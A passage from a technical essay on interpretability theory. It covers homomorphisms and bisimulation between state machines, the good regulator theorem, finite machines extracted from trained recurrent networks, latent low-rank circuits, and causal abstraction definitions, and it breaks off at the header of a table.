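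If we run the two counters side by side from 0 on the same input, they pass through twelve joint states and behave exactly like a counter modulo 12. The modulo 12 counter therefore maps onto each of the two counters. If a network counts modulo 12, two researchers could report different simpler models of it and both be right.

Isomorphic machines can also have different variables. The modulo-6 counter is isomorphic to a parity machine and a modulo-3 counter running side by side, where state 5 corresponds to the pair (1, 2). The modulo-4 counter doesn't split into two parity machines, because both would return to their starting states after two ones. Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *From monoliths to modules*, look for similar decompositions in machines with random outputs.

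### Regulators as models

The best-known claim of isomorphism in this area comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In the abstract of *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim that a regulator can be "maximally both successful and simple" only if it is isomorphic with the system it regulates. They conclude that a brain that regulates its body efficiently must build models of its environment.

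Their theorem concerns a system whose state $s$ occurs with a fixed probability, and a regulator that responds with an action $r$. The state and the action together determine an outcome $z$. Regulation is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy.

Suppose that in some state $s$ the regulator sometimes chooses an action that leads to $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy, so an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator always picks the same one. Its action is then a function of the system's state, $r = h(s)$.

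The theorem provides only this function $h$, which need not be one-to-one. For example, a thermostat that heats below 20 °C and stops above it maps every temperature to one of two actions, so the action doesn't determine the temperature. If one action works best in every state, $h$ is constant, and the regulator counts as a model even though it always does the same thing. The theorem also has no transition rule, so $h$ need not be a homomorphism in the sense used here.

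Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these regulators unnecessarily complex. They also admit that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that one could make almost any claim of isomorphism true by picking a suitable one. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a World Model?* (2025) uses the idea that a model is an isomorphism as a reference point, but judges the premises of Conant and Ashby's theorem highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

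In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) replace the theorem with one that needs fewer assumptions. They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled deterministic machines. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ of acceptable joint states that the coupled system never leaves once inside. An observer can then assign to each agent state $x$ a "belief", the set of environment states $y$ for which $(x,y)$ is in $R$. Since the system stays in $R$, the environment's next state always belongs to the agent's next belief.

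This version covers every good regulator, but the beliefs depend on which $R$ the observer chooses, and they may be trivial. For example, an agent with a single internal state has a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain why simple robots can perform tasks with no apparent model inside them.

### Same behaviour, bisimulation and embedding

Three other relations are easy to confuse with homomorphism. The weakest is having the *same input-output behaviour*. If both counters start at 0 and display only whether their state is odd, they give the same output on every input string.

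A *bisimulation* also relates states. It pairs states from two systems so that partners give the same output and, on every input, move to states that are again partners. One state may have several partners. For example, pairing each state of the modulo-4 counter with every state of the modulo-6 counter that has the same parity gives 12 pairs, which form a bisimulation. So two systems can be bisimilar even when neither maps onto the other. A homomorphism that preserves outputs is the special case in which each state of the larger system has exactly one partner.

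For deterministic machines, two states are bisimilar exactly when they give the same outputs on all future inputs, so bisimulation adds nothing to a complete test of behaviour. Random machines, however, can have the same output probabilities without being bisimilar. Suppose one machine tosses a fair coin at the first step, stores the result and displays it at the second step. Another tosses the coin at the second step and displays the result at once. Their outputs have the same probabilities, but the first machine's "stored heads" state is certain to display heads next. The second machine has no such state, so the two aren't bisimilar.

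An *embedding* is a one-to-one map that preserves transitions and takes the states of a small system to some of the states of a large one. The small system is then isomorphic to part of the large one, and the large system's other states can have any transitions. The leaky low-rank network of the previous section contains an embedded copy of the reduced system, because the reduced rule is exact on the states with $r_\perp = 0$, though not elsewhere.

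A machine can be a homomorphic image of another without being embedded in it, and vice versa. The parity machine is an image of the modulo-4 counter, but the counter contains no copy of it because no two of the counter's states swap places on input 1. If we give the parity machine a third state that it never leaves, the enlarged machine contains a copy of the original but doesn't map onto it. The third state would have to map to a state that stays the same on input 1, and the original has none.

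### Minimal machines

A deterministic machine is *minimal* if it can reach all its states from the start and no two of them give the same outputs on all future inputs. We can find the minimal machine by sorting states into groups with the same output, splitting any group whose members move to different groups on the same input, and repeating until nothing changes.

If a modulo-6 counter reports only whether its state is a multiple of 3, the initial groups are {0, 3} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. On input 1, states 2 and 5 move into {0, 3} while 1 and 4 do not, so the larger group splits into {2, 5} and {1, 4}. No further splits are necessary, and the result is a modulo-3 counter. If the counter reported parity instead, the result would be the parity machine. The minimal machine therefore depends on which outputs it must reproduce.

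Any two minimal deterministic machines with the same behaviour are isomorphic. The isomorphism pairs the states that the two machines reach on the same input string. If two strings lead to the same state of the first machine, any further input produces the same outputs after either string. The same is true in the second machine because it has the same behaviour, and no two of its states have identical future outputs, so both strings lead to the same state there too. The pairing is therefore a function, and by the same argument with the machines swapped, it has an inverse. It preserves transitions because adding a symbol to the string moves both machines to paired states.

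If a recurrent network reports parity correctly on every input string, there is always a homomorphism from its reachable states onto the parity machine. It sends each state to the machine state with the same future outputs. Finding this map therefore teaches us nothing that we didn't already know from the correct outputs. Finding a map is informative when the map is simple, for instance if a single weighted sum of activations gives the parity, or when the proposed model includes intermediate steps that the outputs don't determine.

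### Machines with random outputs

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, extend these ideas to machines that receive inputs and respond at random. They apply them to simulated worlds in which developers could test AI agents before release. A smaller simulation takes less compute, and it is just as good if no agent could distinguish it from the larger one using its own inputs and outputs.

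They call such a machine a transducer. Given a state $s$ and an input $a$, it produces a random output $y$ and moves to a random next state. A homomorphism between transducers consists of three maps, for states, inputs and outputs. If inputs and outputs stay the same and only states merge, the map $\phi$ must satisfy

$$\Pr(y \mid \phi(s), a) = \Pr(y \mid s, a),$$

$$\Pr(s' \mid \phi(s), a, y) = \sum_{\tilde s:\ \phi(\tilde s) = s'} \Pr(\tilde s \mid s, a, y).$$

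States merged into the same group must give each output with the same probability and, given the output, have the same total probability of moving to each group. Each group's starting probability must be the sum of its states' starting probabilities. These conditions extend strong lumpability to models with inputs and outputs.

Rosas and colleagues state that a map satisfies these conditions exactly when its groups form a bisimulation. Their written definition of bisimulation is slightly too weak for this, because it compares the probabilities of outputs and of next groups separately. One state might move to group C after output 0 and to group D after output 1, while another does the reverse, and the two states could still match on both comparisons. Their proof uses the correct condition, which compares the joint probabilities of the output and the next group.

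Rosas and colleagues illustrate the reduction in states with a robot that sees only the colour of the top card of a 13-card deck, and can either move that card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. The deck has about 6.2 billion orders, but all orders with the same pattern of colours are bisimilar. If six cards are red, 1,716 patterns remain. They suggest a model with about $13^2$ states, which counts the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle. This works until the robot has gone through the whole deck once. After that the colours repeat, and the model must also record their order.

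With random machines, merging bisimilar states may not produce the smallest machine. The machine that stores its coin toss has four states (start, stored heads, stored tails and finished), and none can merge because no two are bisimilar. The machine that tosses late produces the same outputs with three states. If we allow negative "probabilities", an algebraic procedure can reduce machines further, but we can no longer run the result by sampling one state after another. Rosas and colleagues see this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability.

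Uniqueness returns if we only allow *predictive* machines, whose states contain no information about future outputs beyond what past inputs and outputs provide. The machine that stores its toss isn't predictive, because its hidden state contains the result before the machine outputs it. We build the smallest predictive machine by grouping all histories that give the same probabilities for future outputs under every sequence of future inputs. Rosas and colleagues prove that every predictive machine becomes isomorphic to this one once we merge its bisimilar states.

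### Comparing two trained networks

Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, and strict isomorphism would be too much to ask of networks with different sizes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, look for a standard stricter than equal outputs but looser than isomorphism. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and they try to detect this without first working out what either interpretation is.

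Comparing two networks only makes sense at a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva prove that otherwise any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, since we can describe each by a single variable that computes the output directly from the input. They also show that a larger network can contain both by running them in parallel and averaging their outputs. Similarly, the modulo-4 and modulo-6 counters both simplify to parity, and both are simplifications of the modulo-12 counter.

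The Congruity test creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's, in both directions. If two networks share an interpretation, a variant of the first should be closer to its original about half the time and closer to the second network the other half, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0 if the variant is always closer to its original.

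Sun and Toneva first applied the test to networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that look for duplicates, and compiled each into a transformer. For each algorithm they trained 100 variants with between 2 and 6 layers, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding networks.

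The separation is impressive, but some of the similarity comes from the training method, which pushed each variant to match the internal states of its compiled original.

They then tested pretrained language models. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two GPT-2 models solve this task with one circuit, while models from the Pythia family share a different one. With ten variants per model and 200 sentences, Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply what they learn about this task to one with 2.8 billion.

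But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could lower the score between them even if their algorithms were the same. Two of the Pythia models each had an unexpectedly high score with one GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

In a last experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2: predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, as they had expected for tokens that depend mostly on grammar. The baseline of 0.48 is hard to interpret because it is higher than the average of 0.43 within the sorting group, which included networks they had built to use different algorithms.

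## Small models recovered from trained recurrent networks

Any network that outputs the correct parity has a homomorphism onto the two-state parity machine, but the map may be too complicated to explain anything. Recovering a small model from the positions of the network's states or from its weights is more informative. Researchers have done this for recurrent networks trained on simple tasks, and some of their small models predict the network much better than others.

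### From a tree of states to a finite machine

van Rossem and Saxe trained their 100-unit parity network on every string of zeros and ones up to length 10, about two thousand strings in all. The network then gave correct answers on strings up to length 10,000. Since the training never penalised mistakes on longer strings, they looked for a finite machine inside the network that would explain this. Their extraction procedure has four steps:

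1. Run the network on each training string and record the 100 activations after the last symbol.
2. Count two of these vectors as the same state if they are closer together than 1% of the standard deviation of all the vectors.
3. For each state and each possible next symbol, apply the network's update once and note which state it leads to.
4. Apply the network's output layer to each state to find the state's output.

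If two strings lead to exactly the same vector, adding the same symbols to both will again lead to the same vector, so closure holds automatically. Vectors that are only close could move apart as more symbols follow. The correct answers at length 10,000 suggest that any such divergence didn't affect the output here.

Repeating the extraction throughout training showed how the machine developed. At first the machine had few states, because the small initial weights kept all the vectors close together, and its outputs were random. The number of states then grew until each training string had its own. These states formed a tree, in which every added symbol led to a new branch, and the network had in effect memorised the answers. Once the training error reached zero, states began to merge and transitions led back to existing states. When the machine became finite, the error fell at all string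 lengths at once.

A finite machine that gives the right output on all training strings is correct on strings of any length if each of its states contains at least one string of nine symbols or fewer. All strings in a state share an output, so they have the same parity. Adding a symbol to a state's short string gives another training string, which also has the right output. Every transition therefore changes parity exactly when it should.

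van Rossem and Saxe state a weaker condition, that the training set must contain all strings up to the number of states in the task's own machine, which is two for parity. This is not enough. A modulo-4 counter of ones that outputs 0, 1, 0 and 0 in its four states is right on every string of up to two symbols, but wrong on 111.

### Why states merge

Suppose two strings should give the same output, and the network is already right on the first. Nearby vectors give similar outputs, so moving the second string's vector towards the first string's vector improves the second string's output. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, can therefore pull the two vectors together.

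van Rossem and Saxe turn this into a simplified model of two nearby vectors and the $J$ continuations that can follow either string in the training data. They let training move the vectors and adjust the outputs independently, and they treat the outputs as linear near the two vectors. The squared distance between the vectors at the end of training is then

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}A + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}A^2 + B^2}.$$

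$B$ measures the difference between the correct outputs after the two strings. $A$ is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with $J$ and with how strongly the outputs initially depend on the difference between the vectors. $D$ is zero only if $B = 0$ and $A$ is not positive. So two states can merge only if they require the same output after every continuation.

The condition on $A$ reduces to a rough estimate,

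$$C < J\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant, $G$ is the factor (below 1) by which one update initially shrinks distances, $m$ is the length of the shorter string, and $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation. Here $n = 0$, because the network must also give an answer when nothing follows. With $G = 0.5$ and the same $J$, going from strings of three symbols to strings of six makes the right-hand side eight times larger. The model therefore predicts that short strings may never merge, and that merging requires enough data and small initial weights.

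The experiments matched these predictions. Mergers began only above a certain string length. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary. All of these networks fitted their training data, so training accuracy could not show which ones contained a finite machine. The average distance between states never fell during training, so the states didn't merge just because they were all moving closer together.

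The networks merged 103,460 pairs of states, and every pair agreed on all future outputs. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it sounds, because a network that merged an odd and an even string would have given both nearly the same output and been wrong on one of them. I find the predictions about string length, data and initial weights more convincing, because correct outputs alone don't guarantee them.

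Many pairs that could have merged did not. Some strings were too short, and some longer pairs may never have come close enough during training. The final machine therefore had far more than two states, although standard minimisation reduced it to the two-state parity machine. Both machines predict parity perfectly, but only the larger one shows that the network still distinguishes between some strings with the same parity.

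van Rossem and Saxe found similar results on tasks defined by random machines with one to seven states, with a different activation function, and with a sudden jump added to the output function. The evidence for transformers is much weaker. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction modulo 96, attention patterns merged but hidden states did not. The count of states also depended heavily on the cutoff, since a much larger or smaller one gave either a single state or the maximum number at every stage of training. And a transformer doesn't apply one update again and again, so mergers don't create transitions back to earlier states as they do in a recurrent network.

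### Low-dimensional activity, rules and weights

When a task involves continuous quantities, such as speed or position, there may be no small set of states to extract. Researchers then look for a few continuous variables instead, and often call a network "low-dimensional" if they expect to find them. The word can describe the network's activity, the rule its variables follow, or its weights.

In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) distinguish two ways to count the dimensions of neural activity, by the number of variables needed to specify a state or by the number of straight directions that the states span. One angle specifies each point on a ring, but a flat ring spans two directions and a bent one spans three or more. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions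 in which activity varies most, measures only the number of straight directions.

Low-dimensional activity doesn't imply a closed rule or low-rank weights. In the earlier two-unit network whose sum is closed only when the units are equal, the activity soon settles close to a line, but the weights have full rank. A closed rule doesn't require low-rank weights either, since the weights also have full rank in the companion example, where the sum is closed on all states.

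Low-rank weights give a closed rule in networks with the right form of update, as derived earlier, but the activity can still span many directions. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* shows this in networks trained to sort sequences of numbers. The number of directions their activity spanned grew with the number of neurons, but not with the rank of the weights. High-dimensional brain recordings are therefore compatible with a rule that has only a few variables.

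### A two-variable memory

The same work introduces the term *latent processing unit* for a closed set of variables in a network whose weights could be adjusted to give those variables almost any rule. Its main example is a network that stores two bits, which record whether the last pulse on each of two input channels was positive or negative. Training kept the rank of the recurrent weights at 2, so the small model was built in from the start.

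This network applies the nonlinearity after the weights, so its two variables $\kappa = N^\top r$ are closed on all states:

$$\tau \frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + N^\top \tanh(M\kappa + Bu + b).$$

Here $r$ is the network's activity, $u$ the external input, $B$ the input weights and $b$ a constant. Without input, the rule has four stable points, one for each memory. An input on the first channel removes two of these points, so the network can no longer hold the corresponding memories. Because $u$ appears in the small rule, we can work this out without simulating all the neurons.

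The rule also predicts what happens when an experimenter changes the activity directly. The matrix $M$ determines how each neuron responds to $\kappa$, and $N$ determines how much the neuron contributes to $\kappa$. A neuron with zero weights in $N$ could therefore reflect the memory perfectly without affecting it. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* tests this by adding 100 such neurons and connecting all the neurons at random, with weights about twice as variable as the structured ones. Stimulating the original neurons changed the stored memory, but stimulating the added ones left it unchanged, and the network soon returned to its previous state.

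If brains work this way, only stimulation along a few directions should have a lasting effect on behaviour, however many directions the activity spans. Testing this would require precise control over thousands of individual neurons. Networks trained only on the memory task had few, if any, neurons that reflected the memory without contributing to it, so training doesn't always produce this kind of redundancy.

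Neurons can also change what they respond to without destroying the memory. Random changes to $M$ at right angles to the directions in $N$ left all four stable points in place, even with a standard deviation of 0.8. Changes along those directions removed all four points at a standard deviation of only 0.1.

### An eight-node circuit in a network of 50 units

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, recover a small circuit from a 50-unit network whose weights they did not restrict to low rank. The network learned a decision task that neuroscientists also use with monkeys. On each trial, a cue indicates whether colour or motion matters. The network then receives a stimulus with both features and must choose left or right according to the relevant one.

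The proposed circuit has eight nodes: two for the context, two for colour, two for motion and two for the choice. Its state $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \max(0,\ wx + w_{\text{in}}u),$$

and a matrix $Q$ with eight orthonormal columns converts it into a pattern of network activity, $y = Qx$. The method adjusts $Q$ and the circuit's weights until the circuit reproduces both the network's activity and its choices. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity on new trials. In it, each context node inhibits the nodes for the irrelevant feature, so that this feature can't influence the choice.

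A perfect fit would be an embedding in the sense of the previous section, so it would describe the network only within an eight-dimensional subspace. It would not show whether the eight variables remain closed when the activity leaves that subspace.

If the circuit is right, its weights $w$ should also be present in the large network, with $Q^\top W Q \approx w$, where $W$ is the network's recurrent weight matrix. Langdon and Engel had not used $W$ to fit the circuit, so this was an independent check. The correlation between $Q^\top W Q$ and $w$ was 0.89.

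This agreement doesn't show that activity stays in the subspace. In the same two-unit network, the state (1, 0) moves to (0.5, 0.2). With $Q = (1, 0)^\top$, we get $Q^\top W Q = 0.5$, which suggests that activity along the first unit halves. But the second unit has also become active, and it then affects the first. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) faced a similar problem in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, when they built networks to follow chosen systems with random noise. Matching the rule within the subspace was not enough because activity outside it could interfere, so they restricted the weights, inputs and noise so that activity starting in the subspace never leaves it.

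Langdon and Engel didn't build their network this way, so their strongest evidence comes from interventions. Changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ of the circuit corresponds to adding a multiple of $q_i q_j^\top$ to the network's weights, where $q_i$ is column $i$ of $Q$. They first weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. The circuit predicts that colour will then affect choices on motion trials, and this happened in the full network. Weakening the connection from "red" to "right" made both the circuit and the network choose right less often on colour trials.

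They also stimulated the network's activity along two directions. One came from a linear decoder, a weighted sum of activations trained to report the motion stimulus, and the other was the circuit's own motion direction. Information about motion stayed strong along the decoder's direction even when motion was irrelevant, which seems to contradict the inhibitory circuit. But stimulation along that direction had little effect on choices, while equally strong stimulation along the circuit's direction shifted choices on motion trials as expected.

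The small circuit also varies from network to network. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks to similar accuracy and fitted circuits to each. Good fits to the same network had nearly identical weights (average correlation 0.98). Across networks, the circuits fell into three clusters, which all used inhibition but differed in how evenly they treated the stimuli. A circuit from one cluster fitted the activity of networks from another significantly worse, so the task alone doesn't determine the circuit.

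Circuits fitted to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys again showed inhibition of the irrelevant feature. But the eight-dimensional subspaces contained only 11% and 7% of the variance in the recordings. When Langdon and Engel removed the connections between the circuit's nodes and refitted the same data, most of the apparent inhibition disappeared. The finding therefore depends on the form of the small model, and they couldn't check it by intervening in the monkeys' brains. Suppression was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which supports the inhibitory circuit, but this evidence is only correlational.

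### Weak connections that correct errors

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, found that a small description captures a network's main activity but misses much of what the network needs. They trained a network of 512 units by reinforcement learning to move along a track, stop in a reward zone, and continue to the end. The speed varied at random from step to step. On half the trials no cue marked the reward zone, so the network had to keep track of its position by adding up its movements.

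The first two principal components of the activity formed a loop that matched positions on the track. Hawes and Nolan showed that these components influence the agent's decision to stop by holding both at fixed values while the simulation continued. With values that normally occur far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. With values from just before the zone or inside it, the agent stopped all along the track.

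However, the network needed the first 15 components to collect more than 99% of rewards, and more than 35 when the speeds differed from those in training. The sixth component accounted for 4.1% of the variance, but holding it at zero reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. The drop was probably not a side effect of forcing the network into unnatural states, because its activity stayed within the usual range. Holding components fixed gave similar results in 92 trained networks with different architectures and random seeds.

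The leading components were also a poor guide to which units mattered. Hawes and Nolan silenced each unit's connections to the rest of the network and measured how far the preferred stopping point moved. When they used this measure to choose units, changing the activity of fewer than 2% of them shifted the stopping point predictably. When they chose units by their contribution to the leading components instead, they had to change many more.

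The recurrent weight matrix was split into 512 matrices of rank 1, called modes, which were ordered by strength. The two strongest modes produced most of the activity in the first two components. The network still earned more than 75% of rewards with only its five strongest modes, but it needed at least 224 to earn more than 99%, and more than 128 to stop accurately at new speeds.

The weaker modes corrected errors. After a sudden change in speed, activity in the two leading modes no longer matched the agent's true position. In the full network, this activity returned to the right value one step later. When Hawes and Nolan removed all but the two leading modes just before that step, the error remained. Removing the connections from the weaker modes to the leading ones reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero.

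The two leading modes therefore don't form a closed pair of variables, because their current values don't always determine their next ones. Activity that has overshot the true position may have the same values in these two modes as correct activity for a position further along the track. At the next step, the weaker modes correct the overshoot but don't alter the activity that was already correct.

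A small closed rule may exist despite the high-rank weights. One rule with a single variable is that the agent's correct new position is its old position plus the distance it has just moved. The full network follows this rule more closely than its low-rank versions do. Adding one or two variables for recent speed might be enough to predict the corrections as well, but Hawes and Nolan didn't test this.

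They obtained similar results in a two-dimensional maze. With 64 modes the agent still earned the maximum reward, but it took less efficient routes and its activity indicated its position less accurately. In both tasks they removed modes from a trained network without retraining it, so the mode counts apply only to these networks. A network trained with low-rank weights from the start might need fewer.

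## What causal abstraction adds to matching state transitions

Consider a network that receives one bit, copies it into two units and outputs the value of the second unit:

$$U_1 = X, \qquad U_2 = X, \qquad Y = U_2.$$

A simpler model with one inner variable, $B = X$ and $C = B$, describes this network correctly if we read $B$ from $U_2$, but not if we read it from $U_1$. Normal runs can't reveal the error, because $U_1$ equals $B$ and the output equals $C$ on both possible inputs. But if we give the network an input of 1 and set $U_1$ to 0, the model predicts an output of 0, while the network still outputs 1 because nothing in it uses $U_1$.

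A test of closure on all states would also have exposed this mistake. The states (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same $U_1$ but lead to different outputs. The network never visits (0, 1) by itself, so we have to create that state by intervention. Causal abstraction makes such interventions part of the definition. In its stricter forms, it also requires that we can change each variable of the simpler model separately inside the network, which closure on all states doesn't guarantee.

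### Exact transformation

The most general definition in common use comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. It needs two maps. The state map $\tau$ takes the values of all the network's variables in a run, from input to output, to values of the simpler model's variables. The intervention map $\omega$ takes each allowed intervention on the network to an intervention on the simpler model. Write $L$ for the network, $H$ for the simpler model and $L_i$ for the network under intervention $i$. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, $H$ is an *exact transformation* of $L$ if

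$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every allowed $i$. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and map the result. On the right, we map the intervention first and then run the simpler model. Both routes must lead to the same values. The equation has the same form as the condition for a homomorphism, with an intervention in place of a single step. (For systems with randomness, the two routes must give the same probability distribution.)

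Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol research to illustrate a failure. Doctors once considered total cholesterol a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the risk in some experiments and decreased it in others. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the risk. In a model that contains only the total, both diets correspond to the same intervention, so the model can't predict both effects correctly.

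The map $\omega$ must satisfy two more conditions. It must be surjective, so that every intervention we consider on the simpler model corresponds to an intervention on the network. It must also preserve order. If one intervention on the network does everything that another does and more, the same must be true of their counterparts in the simpler model. Suppose that unit $X_1$ is always 1, unit $X_2$ varies, and the simpler model keeps only their sum. Setting $X_2$ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting both units to 0 makes it 0. In the network, the second intervention keeps the first and also sets $X_1$. In the simpler model, we would have to replace the first intervention, because the sum can't be set to both 1 and 0. The simpler model predicts the result of each intervention correctly, but it misrepresents which interventions we can combine.

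Whether a transformation is exact depends on the allowed interventions. If we can only choose the input of the copying network, even the faulty reading of $B$ from $U_1$ is an exact transformation. Rubenstein and colleagues give a more useful example, in which one group of variables feeds linearly into another and the simpler model keeps only the average of each group. This transformation is exact if every variable in the first group has the same total weight on the second and every intervention sets a whole group at once. Setting a single variable doesn't fix its group's average, so it has no counterpart in the simpler model.

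### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Exact transformation also holds between some models that have little to do with each other. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2019) tighten the definition in several steps to exclude these cases.

Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1, and never receives the input (1, 1). A model that outputs 1 when *at least* one bit is 1 matches the network on every input it receives. If we allow no interventions, this model is an exact transformation of the network, although the two would disagree on (1, 1). Beckers and Halpern therefore define a *uniform transformation*, which must work for every probability distribution over the inputs.

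Their example for this step is more extreme. They take two unrelated models, allow no interventions and map every state of one model to a single outcome of the other. Because this state map is constant, its result is the same for every distribution of inputs and the match survives, so they are mistaken when they write that neither model is a uniform transformation of the other. Their separate requirement that the state map be surjective, meaning that it reaches every state of the simpler model, does exclude the example. Surjectivity also prevents the "simpler" model from being more detailed than the original. Without it, we could add a switch to a model, let the new model behave arbitrarily whenever the switch is off, and map every state of the original to one in which the switch is on.

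The intervention map can also hide differences between models. Suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, and the two variables are independent in a second. In the first model we may only set $X_1$, and in the second we may only set both variables to the same value. If "set $X_1$ to 0" corresponds to "set both to 0", and likewise for 1, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though $X_1$ affects $X_2$ only in the first.

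Beckers and Halpern respond by deriving $\omega$ from the state map $\tau$ instead of letting us choose it. For an intervention $i$ on the network, they apply $\tau$ to every setting of the network's variables that agrees with $i$. If the results are exactly the settings that agree with some intervention $j$ on the simpler model, then $\omega(i) = j$. Otherwise $i$ has no counterpart. In the example above, the state map leaves both variables as they are, so "set $X_1$ to 0" can only correspond to itself.

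In one example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and a simpler model records only the number of yes votes in each group and who wins. Fixing all 33 votes in a group determines its total, so this intervention corresponds to setting that total in the simpler model. Fixing only one voter's vote at yes has no counterpart, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33, while an intervention on the total sets it to a single value.

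A model is an *abstraction* (or $\tau$-abstraction) of a network if it matches under the derived $\omega$, the state map is surjective, and a second surjective map relates the inputs of the two models. We can still choose which interventions to allow. A *strong abstraction* removes this choice by requiring that every intervention on the simpler model have a counterpart in the network, and that the two models agree on every network intervention for which $\omega$ is defined. This excludes the faulty reading of the copied bit, because setting $U_1$ to 0 now counts as setting $B$ to 0, and the outputs differ.

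Some sensible abstractions aren't strong. Suppose the detailed model of an object contains its speed $v$, height $h$ and mass $m$, while the simpler one contains its kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$ and potential energy $9.81mh$. If we fix only the mass, we can still get any pair of energies by choosing the speed and height. The derived $\omega$ therefore maps fixing the mass to no intervention on the simpler model. But if all three quantities are 1 and we set the mass to 2, the energies double from 0.5 and 9.81 to 1 and 19.62. The simpler model is still an abstraction if we only allow interventions that set speed, height and mass together.

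In another example, the detailed model is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, and the simpler model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. If we paint the whole upper half black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels, so we can't always set the upper count without restricting the left count. We can only set both counts together, and some pairs of values are impossible.

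*Constructive abstraction* is strong abstraction with the added requirement that each variable of the simpler model is computed from its own group of network variables, and no two groups may overlap. The state map then consists of one map per group and ignores any leftover network variables. In the pixel example, both counts depend on the upper left quarter, so the groups overlap. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. They also conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, under some minor technical conditions.

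### The pair-matching network with numbers

The thirteen-unit network that Geiger and colleagues built for the pair-matching task shows what such a match involves. The circuit's gates $B_1$ and $B_2$ test whether each pair of inputs matches, and $C$ tests whether the two results agree. In the network, the first hidden row computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1),$$

$$h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3).$$

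Let $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. In a normal run, these are the differences $|x_1 - x_2|$ and $|x_3 - x_4|$. The second hidden row computes

$$\max(0, p - q), \quad \max(0, q - p), \quad \max(0,p), \quad \max(0,q),$$

and the output unit combines these four values with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. Since $p$ and $q$ are never negative in a normal run, the output is

$$y = \max\bigl(0,\ |p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\bigr).$$

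The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but with that sign the network gives the wrong answer when both pairs differ by 1, because it outputs 1.98 instead of 0. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe a larger version of the same network, and their formula for its output subtracts both differences, which confirms that the weights should be negative.

As before, $B_1$ corresponds to the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ and $B_2$ to the pair $(h_3, h_4)$, and each is 1 if its two units are equal and 0 otherwise. $C$ is 1 if $y = 0$ and 0 if $y$ is positive.

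In a normal run on the input (0, 1, 1, 0), the first row is (0, 1, 1, 0), so $p = q = 1$. The second row is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the output is $\max(0, -1.98) = 0$, which we read as $C = 1$. In the circuit, both pairs differ, so $B_1 = B_2 = 0$ and $C = 1$, as in the network.

We run an interchange intervention with (0, 0, 1, 1) as the source input. Its second pair matches, so $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both 0. We copy these values into the run on (0, 1, 1, 0), and the first row becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Now $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, the second row is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$, which we read as $C = 0$. In the circuit, the same intervention sets $B_2$ to 1 while $B_1$ stays at 0, so $C$ is also 0. Without the intervention, both inputs give $C = 1$.

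The later units depend on the first hidden row only through $p$ and $q$. For inputs of 0 and 1, four cases therefore cover every normal run and every interchange intervention on the two pairs:

| $p$ | $q$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Network output $y$ | $C$ read from $y$ | $C$ in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
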